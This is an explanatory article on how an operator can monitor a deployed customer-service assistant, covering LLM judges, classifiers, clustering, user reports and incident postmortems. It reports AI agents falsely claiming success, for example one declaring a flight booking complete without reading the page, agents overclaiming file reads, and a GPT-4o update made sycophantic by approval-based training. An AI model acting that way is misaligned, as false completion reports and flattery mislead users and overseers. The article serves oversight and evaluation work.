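| Admits failure or hands over ("I cannot", "transferring you to a human") and claims no completion | Honest failure | 753 |
| Both or neither | Ambiguous | 361 |

A person checked 200 of these labels and agreed with 91.5% of them (kappa 0.86).

False success made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since telecom was the only domain with such a check and had just 15 false successes.

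Advani examined 1,879 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated personal apps. In each run, the agent had recorded either success or failure in a database, and in 75.8% of them it had recorded success. This figure excludes runs in which the agent recorded nothing, as well as two agent designs that never recorded a failure.

### Word counts against judges

On τ²-bench, the simple models ranked runs much better than the judges did.

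| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Word frequencies, new tasks in familiar domains | 0.83 |
| Word frequencies, trained on airline and tested on retail, or the reverse | 0.69 |
| The same, with 50 labelled examples of each class from the new domain | 0.79 |
| The same, with 100 of each | 0.83 |
| Best LLM judge | 0.64 |

Advani tried five judges with five prompts, some of which told the judge to go through a checklist or work turn by turn. Some judges also received the full task specification, which the agent had not seen. No combination scored above 0.65.

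The judges relied heavily on confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete when the agent claimed completion than when it admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. When Advani had a model rewrite honest final messages as confident claims of success, without changing what the agents had done, two judges each changed their verdict in 24% of cases.

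One objection is that the word-frequency result is circular. The labels come from phrases in the last message, so a model trained on that message might only relearn the phrases. Advani used three controls:

1. Removing the 30 most important terms lowered AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.939.
2. Training on everything except the last message gave 0.924, against 0.934 for the last message alone.
3. In AppWorld, the labels came from a database field and the model used only the sequence of tool calls. Its AUROC was 0.95 on new tasks.

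The tests that remove the terms or the message are fairly reassuring, although in both, the same tasks can appear in training and testing. The AppWorld control is weaker than it looks because it compares false successes only with honest failures, not with successful runs. An operator could tell false successes from honest failures by reading the database field.

The same design makes the judges' best AppWorld score, 0.54, hard to interpret. The judges had to decide whether the agent had completed its task. Because all the runs had failed, a perfect judge would have answered "no" every time and scored 0.5.

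In the study's most practical comparison, each method flagged the 10% of runs it ranked as most suspicious. The word-frequency model caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the published precision figures imply that nearly half the runs in the judge's test were false successes, compared with about 7% in the word-frequency model's test. When nearly half the runs are failures, a judge that flags 10% of runs can catch at most about a fifth of the failures. AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of failures, so it is the fairer comparison, and the word-frequency model still scores higher on it. That model also takes about 1 millisecond per run, while the judge takes 4 seconds.

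The drop to 0.69 in a new domain matters most to the airline. A model trained on another company's transcripts would learn that company's vocabulary, so the airline should label at least 50 to 100 examples of each class from its own transcripts.

### A better refusal scanner

The judges in Advani's study included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. False success is also a hard test for a judge, because the decisive evidence may be in a database. Refusals should be easier, since the evidence is in the text. Dubois and colleagues replaced their keyword search with an LLM judge in five steps:

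1. They defined four labels: no refusal; partial refusal, where the agent objects but makes real progress; indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so; and critical refusal, where it never tries.
2. They gave the judge whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later.
3. They ran it on 10 transcripts, then 20. The judge sometimes carried on with the puzzle instead of grading it, so they clarified its job in the prompt. It also had to explain each label and cite the relevant messages.
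4. They labelled a *validation set* by hand, to compare with the judge's output.
5. They reviewed the results and found agents that gave up and claimed the puzzle was unsolvable. They added this behaviour to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the judge again.

On 400 samples, the judge chose the right one of the four labels 99.0% of the time. Its F1 score for whether a refusal had occurred was 0.998. F1 combines precision and sensitivity:

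F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

An F1 of 0.998 is nearly perfect, whereas a classifier with 50% precision and 75% sensitivity has an F1 of 0.60. However, one researcher labelled the validation set, and a classifier tested again on the same set after the definition changes may score higher than it would on new transcripts. The airline should set aside a second batch of transcripts that nobody uses to refine the prompt.

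Dubois and colleagues also advise including transcripts that the classifier did not flag, and validating again whenever the judge's underlying model changes.

High agreement alone is weak evidence that a classifier is accurate. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a judge with a rule-based check of whether tool results supported an agent's answer. They agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 runs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09 because both rejected most answers. Human labels can also be wrong. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert rechecked 30 apparently successful runs from a public test set and found that 8 had failed.

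### What the judge receives

The information a judge receives can matter more than the choice of model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages, then replied that they didn't contain enough information to answer. A judge that received only the reply flagged no errors in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

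Kumar and colleagues tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on claims that people had checked against a source.

| | Worst judge | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Without the source | 0.565 | 0.587 |
| With the source | 0.775 | 0.795 |

The worst judge with access to the source easily beat the best judge without it. Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source text kept 98% of the sensitivity they had with the full source.

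*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives its judge the agent's instructions and policy, the success criteria, the available tools and the full conversation. Where possible, the judge also receives a program's record of which tools the agent used. It decides whether the agent completed the task and scores it from 1 to 5 on following the prescribed steps.

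Its prompt also restricts the judge to assessing the agent on information the agent had. This assigns blame fairly, but it would miss errors caused by stale retrieval. To catch an outdated fee, the judge needs the current fee table and a separate question about whether the answer was correct.

Sometimes the best input for a classifier is something other than the transcript. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents falsely claimed to have read files in full. A program recorded which files' contents the agent had received, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared that record with the agent's final report.

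### Newer judges, in tests and in use

Several 2026 studies are more favourable to judges than Advani's. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), agents took over computer tasks that already contained an error. GPT-5.6 Terra judged whether each agent had recognised the error, and agreed with human labels on 92.2% of 245 runs (kappa 0.773). The judge could decide this from the text because it could look for explicit recognition in the agent's reasoning.

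*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that its judge could generally identify false success from the tool calls. In one run, an agent claimed to be looking at a reservation page without having taken the snapshot it needed to read the page. It added two flights to the user's calendar as "confirmed" and reported that the booking was complete.

Automated classifiers still have difficulty with long transcripts. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared labels from three judges, including Gemini 3 Flash, with human labels on 200 coding runs. The judges' labels closely matched the human ones on whether an agent had read the necessary files or damaged its environment. The judges had difficulty determining whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking every action through a long log.

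There is less evidence from live systems. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency. A large judge model assessed its answers against the real resolutions of closed support tickets. The first set of criteria compared each answer with what the human operator had done, so the judge marked the assistant down for only proposing steps, although it had no ability to carry them out. The judge reported a hallucination rate of 60% before a person audited 20 verdicts and found the mistake. After the correction, a check of 21 new verdicts found about 76% of them sound. In one of the unsound verdicts, the judge had failed an answer that matched the real resolution almost word for word.

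Judges therefore seem good at specific questions that the supplied text can settle. This doesn't show that they can tell whether a conversation succeeded when the text doesn't contain the answer.

### Clustering

Rules, trained models and most judges look for failures that somebody has already defined. Clustering groups similar records without such definitions, so it can reveal unexpected patterns. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that converts every step of an agent's run into a vector. An algorithm groups nearby vectors, and a language model names each group based on a small sample of its steps.

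At the airline, clustering might reveal 300 conversations in which the assistant searched for seats with the same unrecognised cabin name. Once someone notices the group, a simple rule can find new cases. Dar's system turns known bugs into automatic checks this way. Dar considers clustering by vectors cheap enough to run on every step. Text patterns cost even less but cover only part of the data, while general language models cover all of it but are expensive.

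Clustering measures how similar replies are, though, not whether they are correct. A reply that quotes a $40 change fee and one that quotes $90 will have almost the same vector and probably end up in the same group. Dar also warns that long blocks of code can distort the groups, and that old groups may fit poorly when agents' behavior changes.

In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), researchers clustered short descriptions of agent failures. Most clusters contained only one to three descriptions, and the grouping depended on the embedding model and on how similar two descriptions had to be before they were grouped together.

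Another approach is to have a language model describe each conversation and then to cluster the descriptions. *TraceDance* (2026) used this method to sort 20,000 real sessions from two agent programs, Claude Code and OpenClaw, by subject and type of task. Some systems of this kind also aim to protect users' privacy.

### When most flags are false alarms

Suppose the airline's assistant handles 100,000 conversations and 1% of them are failures. A classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would produce these results:

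| | Failures | Sound conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 800 / 5,750, or about 14%, so staff would have to read about seven flagged conversations to find one real failure, compared with about 100 chosen at random. An airline that reported the flagged share, 5.75%, as its failure rate without correcting for the classifier's errors would overstate the rate almost sixfold.

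Better sensitivity would hardly help, because precision would rise only to 17% even if the classifier caught all 1,000 failures. At the original sensitivity, reaching 50% precision would require a specificity of about 99.2%, or at most 800 false alarms on the 99,000 sound conversations. By the rule of three, the airline would need to test the classifier on about 370 sound transcripts without a single false alarm to be confident that its specificity is that high.

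Small validation sets can hide a judge's low precision. One of Mohammadi's judges caught 86% of planted faults and raised no false alarms on 100 sound runs. With so few sound runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of real runs were faulty, its precision (the share of flagged runs that are actually faulty) could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. If 1% were faulty, it could be as low as 19%.

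Naagarajan and Streif had the same difficulty with a detector that measures how far an agent's internal activations are from those in successful runs. At a 10% false-alarm rate, its precision was 25% when 5% of runs failed and 6% when 1% did. They recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should read first.

A second classifier could recheck the 5,750 flagged conversations. If it had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would keep 640 of the real failures and about 248 of the false alarms, raising precision to 72%. In practice, two classifiers often make the same mistakes.

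### Shared blind spots

If the judge and the assistant are versions of the same model, they may share the same outdated belief about baggage rules. The judge will then approve the assistant's mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then the share that both accept is

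p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims, but with an error correlation of 0.36 the share rises to 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or about 9.8%.

Using a judge from another model family may only slightly reduce the errors it shares with the model it checks. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates also mattered, so an accurate judge from the same family may be better than a weak one from another. The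 models judged fixed claims, and errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges another's writing.

Other studies also found little benefit from mixing providers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The panel provided about as much information as two independent judges, and the best single judge did at least as well as the whole panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between LLM judges and small models built to return decisions instead of text.

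Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that needs no human labels. The operator gives each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "the refund was issued" and "the refund was not issued". If a judge marks both as true, one verdict must be wrong. The check misses a judge that marks the false claim as true and the true claim as false, because its two verdicts are consistent with each other.

Giving a classifier a different source of evidence is likely to help more than changing its model. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the final state of an application matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 computer tasks, while an LLM judge that used the action log and screenshots matched them on 95.

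### Classifiers that fail silently

A classifier can stop working without raising an error, and its dashboard then shows no alerts, just as it would if the assistant were working perfectly. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found such a case at a company whose assistant takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automatic check reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them.

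The LLM judge behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug for 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the shopping cart or the step where customers confirm an order. But the judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The scores also had no effect on the final verdict. A conversation failed only if the assistant crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule.

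A program generated these conversations and was designed to include many difficult situations, so the miss rate doesn't apply to ordinary customers. But the broken connection would have hidden failures in any conversation.

Planted failures, which can test human readers, can also reveal a weak classifier or a broken connection. The tester runs the classifier on both the altered transcript and the sound original. Mohammadi's results show why the sound version is necessary:

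| Judge | Flagged planted faults | Flagged sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, given only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| The same model, given every step and told to check each one | 86% | 0% |
| 8-billion-parameter model, given every step and told to check each one | 99% | 100% |

The smallest model caught nearly every fault by flagging almost everything. The judge that received only the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with four types of fault that left the reply unchanged. It flagged the fault-free versions of those runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

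The judge that checked every step still missed most of the invented promises that Mohammadi added to the reply. It caught one wording, an apology with a voucher, 8 times out of 8, but caught three others only once in 42 attempts in total. One of these three was "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the run mentioned a subscription. A majority vote over three runs of the judge tripled the cost and didn't help, because the runs mostly missed the same faults.

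In this test, the step-checking judge caught planted early stops more often than real ones. When a model ran the support desk, it stopped too early on its own in 13 of 60 runs. A rerun of the judge flagged only 6 of those 13, compared with 44 of 50 planted early stops. The airline should therefore add real failures to its test set as staff find them.

The airline could send a few such pairs through the system every week, from the log to the screen where staff read alerts. The pairs should cover each failure type and use varied wording. If a planted false success doesn't appear on that screen, staff can check whether the classifier missed it or the alert wasn't delivered.

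## User reports, ratings and behaviour

The airline's customers read the assistant's replies anyway, and they know things that a log classifier doesn't, such as which of two Friday flights they meant. Some of them tell the airline when an answer is wrong. The number of reports depends on four quantities:

reports = conversations × failure rate × chance that the user notices × chance that a user who notices reports it

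Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations, about ten weeks of traffic, and 1% of them fail. Customers notice half of the failures, and 2% of those who notice press a thumbs-down button or write to the airline. These inputs are only illustrative, but they give

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10

The airline receives 10 reports for 1,000 failures, so the reports have a sensitivity of 1%.

Such a small count makes changes hard to detect. If the failure rate rose by half, the airline would expect 15 reports, but it would get 15 or more about one time in twelve even if the rate stayed the same. The count is also a poor guide to the number of failures. Ten reports could come from 100 failures if every affected customer noticed the failure and one in ten reported it.

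The formula leaves out complaints about sound answers, such as one from a customer who is correctly told that a refund isn't possible. If one in 2,000 of the 99,000 sound conversations led to such a complaint, the airline would receive about 50, five times the number of reports of real failures.

### How many users notice

Surveys can't measure silent failures well, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. Some of the 18% may have encountered hallucinations and believed them.

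Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a more direct test in which an AI persona sometimes invented answers to unanswerable questions. Users accepted these invented answers more than half the time, so the one-half in the example may be too high for convincing fabrications.

Knowing the subject helps users notice errors. Most participants in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on familiar topics. But even experts miss errors they aren't looking for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts who assessed answers to scholarly questions rarely caught invented citation details, and one did so only because the answer got their own name wrong. When they had a list of error types to check against, several kinds of hallucination were among the errors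 they found most often.

An operator can also make errors easier to notice. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that showing people web search results helped them detect hallucinations but lowered their opinion of the system. An operator that judges its assistant by ratings would therefore have a reason not to add this feature.

### How many of them report it

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant at Google. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count from WildFeedback, a dataset of comments people made to ChatGPT during conversations.

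| Where | Kind of feedback | How often users gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 0.6% of turns, 2% of conversations |
| OpenHands | A star rating, requested after each piece of work | About 5% of interactions |
| WildFeedback | Comments in later messages | Just under 4% of about a million conversations |

These rates include praise and cover users who had nothing to report, so none of them measures the last quantity in the formula. The Google logs allow a rough estimate. An automatic analysis found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of turns, or roughly 2,900, and only 32 of those also had a thumbs rating. When these developers expressed an opinion to the assistant, they also rated the turn only about 1% of the time. That is close to the 2% in the example, though professional developers may behave differently from airline customers.

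In WildChat, users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failed conversations, but that figure includes both people who missed the failure and people who noticed it and kept quiet. Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants to find out why people in the second group don't speak up. Many rephrased the request, started a new conversation or switched to another model. Others accepted a poor answer and fixed it themselves because that was faster than explaining the problem. Several struggled to describe what was wrong. Most of the five inexperienced users didn't know they could give feedback.

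A survey in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) suggests that professionals also rarely tell a model about its mistakes. When the 37 respondents who had encountered hallucinations were asked how they responded, 12 mentioned consulting colleagues or experts, 11 mentioned ignoring the error, 11 mentioned giving up the tool, and only one mentioned telling the model.

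Better design can increase the number of reports. Sharma and colleagues built a chat interface with six aids for giving feedback. The 20 people who used both it and ordinary ChatGPT gave more frequent and more useful feedback with the aids. If the airline made a similar change and the reporting rate rose from 2% to 10%, the same 1,000 failures would produce 50 reports instead of 10. Staff would need to know about the redesign to avoid mistaking the increase for a sudden decline in quality.

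### Who complains, and about what

Chen and colleagues received ratings from nearly 1,000 of about 15,000 users. Rated sessions differed from unrated ones mainly in having more user messages. The agent's failures were similar in both, so users who gave no rating probably had much the same problems.

The type of failure matters more, because customers notice some types far more easily than others. The following numbers are again illustrative:

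| Failure | Number | Customers who notice | Of those, customers who report it | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | 100 | 100% | 5% | 5 |
| Outdated refund window | 900 | 10% | 2% | 1.8 |

Replies in the wrong language make up a tenth of these failures but almost three-quarters of the reports. An airline that ranked problems by number of reports would fix the language problem first and might never learn about the refund window problem.

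Users also tend to complain about how an assistant talks. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) sorted 621 cases of dissatisfaction with audio assistants, some into several categories. About 57% mentioned at least one of three problems with how the assistant talked, such as long-winded replies. In comparison, 24% mentioned failure to carry out the task and 13% mentioned misunderstood intent.

Some complaints express a personal preference. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected critical comments from real conversations and used a model to classify whether each would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% as applying to everyone. A person checked 165 of the model's classifications and marked 86% as correct. In one example of a comment that wouldn't apply to everyone, a user asked for a pasta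 recipe and then said it should be vegan. The first answer was a failure only if the user had already mentioned being vegan, which a reviewer can check in the transcript.

### Good ratings for wrong answers

Nahar and colleagues tested how people rate wrong answers compared with refusals. Each of the 599 participants evaluated 18 responses from an AI system. Some responses were correct, some contained planted falsehoods and, in most versions of the experiment, some were refusals such as "I am unable to answer that question." Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals. Explaining refusals made them more acceptable only when they were infrequent.

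The participants didn't have to act on the answers. Someone who missed a flight because of an answer would presumably rate it lower, but people usually rate answers before they experience the consequences. An airline that adjusted its assistant to maximise ratings could end up with an assistant that guesses instead of saying "I don't know".

How much a model agrees with users also affects its ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) created versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions about how much to agree with users. They measured each version's accuracy on a test in which a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. About 400 people then used these versions to discuss policy questions or improve emails.

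| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Ratings from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than the others |
| No special instructions | 59.6% | No significant difference from the agreeable versions |
| Told to agree, even against the facts | 8.7% | No significant difference from the version without instructions |

Users were rating the model's manner of conversation. In the separate test that produced the accuracy figures, that manner led to many more errors when someone pushed for a wrong answer, so users weren't necessarily giving high ratings to false statements. Making the model more agreeable than its default didn't raise its ratings, which suggests that the default was already agreeable enough for most people.

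Users sometimes praise behaviour that the operator wants to prevent. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that some users praised a model to encourage it to keep complying with requests it should have refused.

### What users do next

Since few people press a button, operators also look for indirect signals in behaviour.

| Signal | Possible meaning | Why it can mislead |
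|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing or repeating a request | The reply missed the point | The user may have thought of a better question |
| Correcting the model | The reply was wrong | The user may be wrong |
| Leaving | The user gave up | The user may have what they needed |
| Copying the answer or using the code | The user accepted it | The user may not have checked it |
| Returning another day | The user is satisfied | The user may believe wrong answers, or have no alternative |

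One of Sharma and colleagues' participants admitted to copying and pasting answers without thinking when short of time. Copying is therefore weak evidence that an answer was right.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a system that uses several such signals. Explicit signals have a weight of 1.0, and implicit ones have a weight of 0.8 or 0.5. The system multiplies each weight by its confidence that the signal is present, and sends the conversation for further analysis if the highest product is at least 0.7. For example, if the system is 90% confident that a user rephrased a request, and rephrasing has a weight of 0.8, the product is 0.72, which is above the threshold. Signals with a weight of 0.5 can never reach the threshold, however many are present, because the system doesn't add the products together.

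*TRACE* treats abruptly ending a session as an explicit signal, like a thumbs-down. This would produce many false alarms at the airline, because a customer who gets a quick answer about baggage has no reason to stay.

### How well these signals work

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user's next message reveals dissatisfaction. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% followed such a reply.

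The researchers measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which roughly averages a detector's precision over all possible thresholds. Random guessing would score 17.8%. The best detectors scored about 33%, and GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when given only the user's message. When GPT-5.1 also received the assistant's previous reply, its score fell to about 20%. One likely reason is that it misclassified ordinary changes of topic as dissatisfaction.

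Some detectors worked better when they compared a message with the user's previous one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram profile text, then replied to the result with just "SHORTER". That word contains little information, but the abrupt change in style and length may help reveal the user's dissatisfaction.

Models also miss many explicit comments, although these are easier to recognise than dissatisfaction. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled the user messages in 109 conversations for praise and four kinds of criticism: rephrasing, pointing out an error with a correction, pointing out an error without one, and asking for clarification. GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. The WildFeedback count also relied on automatic identification, so the true share of conversations with comments may be higher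 than 4%.

Behaviour predicts ratings only weakly. Chen and colleagues trained models on 15 features of coding sessions, including the user's tone, the number of messages and whether the agent pushed code to a shared repository. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with users' star ratings, so they accounted for about 8% of the variation. LLM judges that read the whole session did worse, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.23. Such predictions can still help compare two versions of an agent across thousands of sessions, but they are of little use for judging whether a particular session failed.

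Nam and colleagues found that their automatic sentiment labels matched human labels in 75% of a sample. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with 4 for neutral ones. Developers whose messages were more positive in the first four weeks were slightly more likely to return in the next four (correlation 0.15). In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), frustrated messages were among the strongest signs that a person would stop using ChatGPT. In one of its examples, a user thought the model was wrong because a friend had got 84 out of 100. Nam and colleagues point out that sentiment measures how users perceive an answer, whether or not it is correct.

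Researchers disagree about how much operators can learn from comments in later messages. Liu and colleagues used the content of critical comments to improve models and found gains on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the comments are useful and that LLM judges fail to detect the improvement.

The test used 2,000 answers with planted errors, such as a database command that deleted every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve each answer, with and without a simulated user's comment.

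| Model | Fixed the error without the comment | Fixed it with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

In some cases, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error only when it had the comment. A stronger model, used as a judge, preferred the corrected version in only 54.6% of these cases. With real user comments the figure was 34%, but this is much less certain because the automatic check of whether an answer addressed the comment agreed poorly with human labels (kappa 0.24). The planted errors are better evidence that a user's correction can point a reviewer to a mistake that an LLM judge would miss.

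### Claude in August and September 2025

Complaints can also expose faults that affect many conversations at once. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse between 5 August and 18 September, when the last fixes reached all systems.

The longest-running bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but on 29 August a routine change to how the company spread requests across servers increased that share. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had repeated problems while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted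 message.

The other two bugs began on 25 and 26 August and affected how the system chose each piece of text. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A simple rule could detect those characters in a log, but an answer from the wrong server had no such obvious sign.

Users gave the first clear signal. By late August, developers were widely sharing examples of poor answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The reporting formula helps explain why complaints took weeks to build up. Suppose 1% of conversations normally fail, and misrouting spoils one in ten of the requests it affects. Misrouting 0.8% of requests then raises the failure rate to 1.08% and the expected number of reports from 10 to 10.8. Misrouting 16% raises the failure rate to 2.6% and the expected number of reports to 26.

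Several things delayed the diagnosis. Anthropic's tests didn't capture the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bugs caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them with that day's server change. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback.

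Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised better tools for investigating user reports. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Half a year later, Anthropic missed another decline despite its new tests. This time the models and servers were working normally, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes the three product changes that caused the problems.

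| In effect | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Medium reasoning effort by default instead of high, to reduce long waits | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | Deletion of old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour, which a bug repeated on every later turn | Claude became forgetful and repetitive |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100 | The quality of the code fell |

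The problems lasted almost seven weeks in total, and users began to complain soon after the first change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the reported symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the product and which features they relied on. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

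The bug in the second change got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and staff who used the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Users had separately complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because deleting the reasoning also forced the system to process more text from scratch.

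The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop in performance.

Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version customers have, test every change to the system instructions more widely, and introduce risky changes gradually. The company says it could diagnose the problem because people used the product's feedback command or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. A general complaint that the model has got worse can prompt an investigation, but engineers need an example they can rerun. The airline could help by attaching the transcript to every report, if the customer agrees.

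### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users were the first to notice the problems with Claude, but their approval helped a faulty update to GPT-4o reach the public. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the update, which flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI changed the system instructions late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

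The earliest warning came before the release, when some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). But the company's standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it put the positive results ahead of the testers' doubts. After the release, it monitored user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong.

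The update also used ratings in training, by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. This early assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But if the training taught the model to earn approval, a trial that measured approval was unlikely to reveal the problem.

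OpenAI said it would consider blocking a release over problems such as hallucination, deception and personality, even when user trials look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to give more weight to expert testers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

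The airline could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If an update raises the share of thumbs-up ratings, staff should read a random sample of the conversations that received them. Some of those ratings may come from customers who were wrongly told that they can still get a refund after 45 days.

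## Combining the methods and what each costs

Reading transcripts, running classifiers and collecting user reports each miss failures that another method can find. They also differ greatly in speed and price.

| | Reading sampled transcripts | Log classifiers | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures it finds best | Misread requests, claims without support, ignored tool errors | Failures that someone has defined and the text can settle, including rare ones | Failures the user can see, such as a reply in the wrong language |
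| Failures it tends to miss | Rare ones, and any that need outside records | Undefined ones, and any whose evidence is missing from the input | Wrong answers that the user believes |
| Delay | Days, depending on the reading schedule | Minutes to a day | Minutes to weeks, and often no report at all |
| Cost per conversation | About $2 for each one read | $0.001 to $0.06, plus the reading of flags | About $0.001, spread over all conversations |
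| Finds unforeseen failures | Yes, if they are common | Seldom, except through clustering | Yes, if users notice them |
| Gives a failure rate | Yes, from a random sample | Only after a correction | No |

### Where practitioners disagree

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also compares production monitoring, user feedback and manual transcript review. It recommends sorting through feedback constantly and reading a sample of transcripts every week. It likens the methods to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice catches a failure that slips through a hole in another. This works only if the methods miss different failures. All three can miss the airline's outdated refund window if neither the classifier nor the reader has the current policy.

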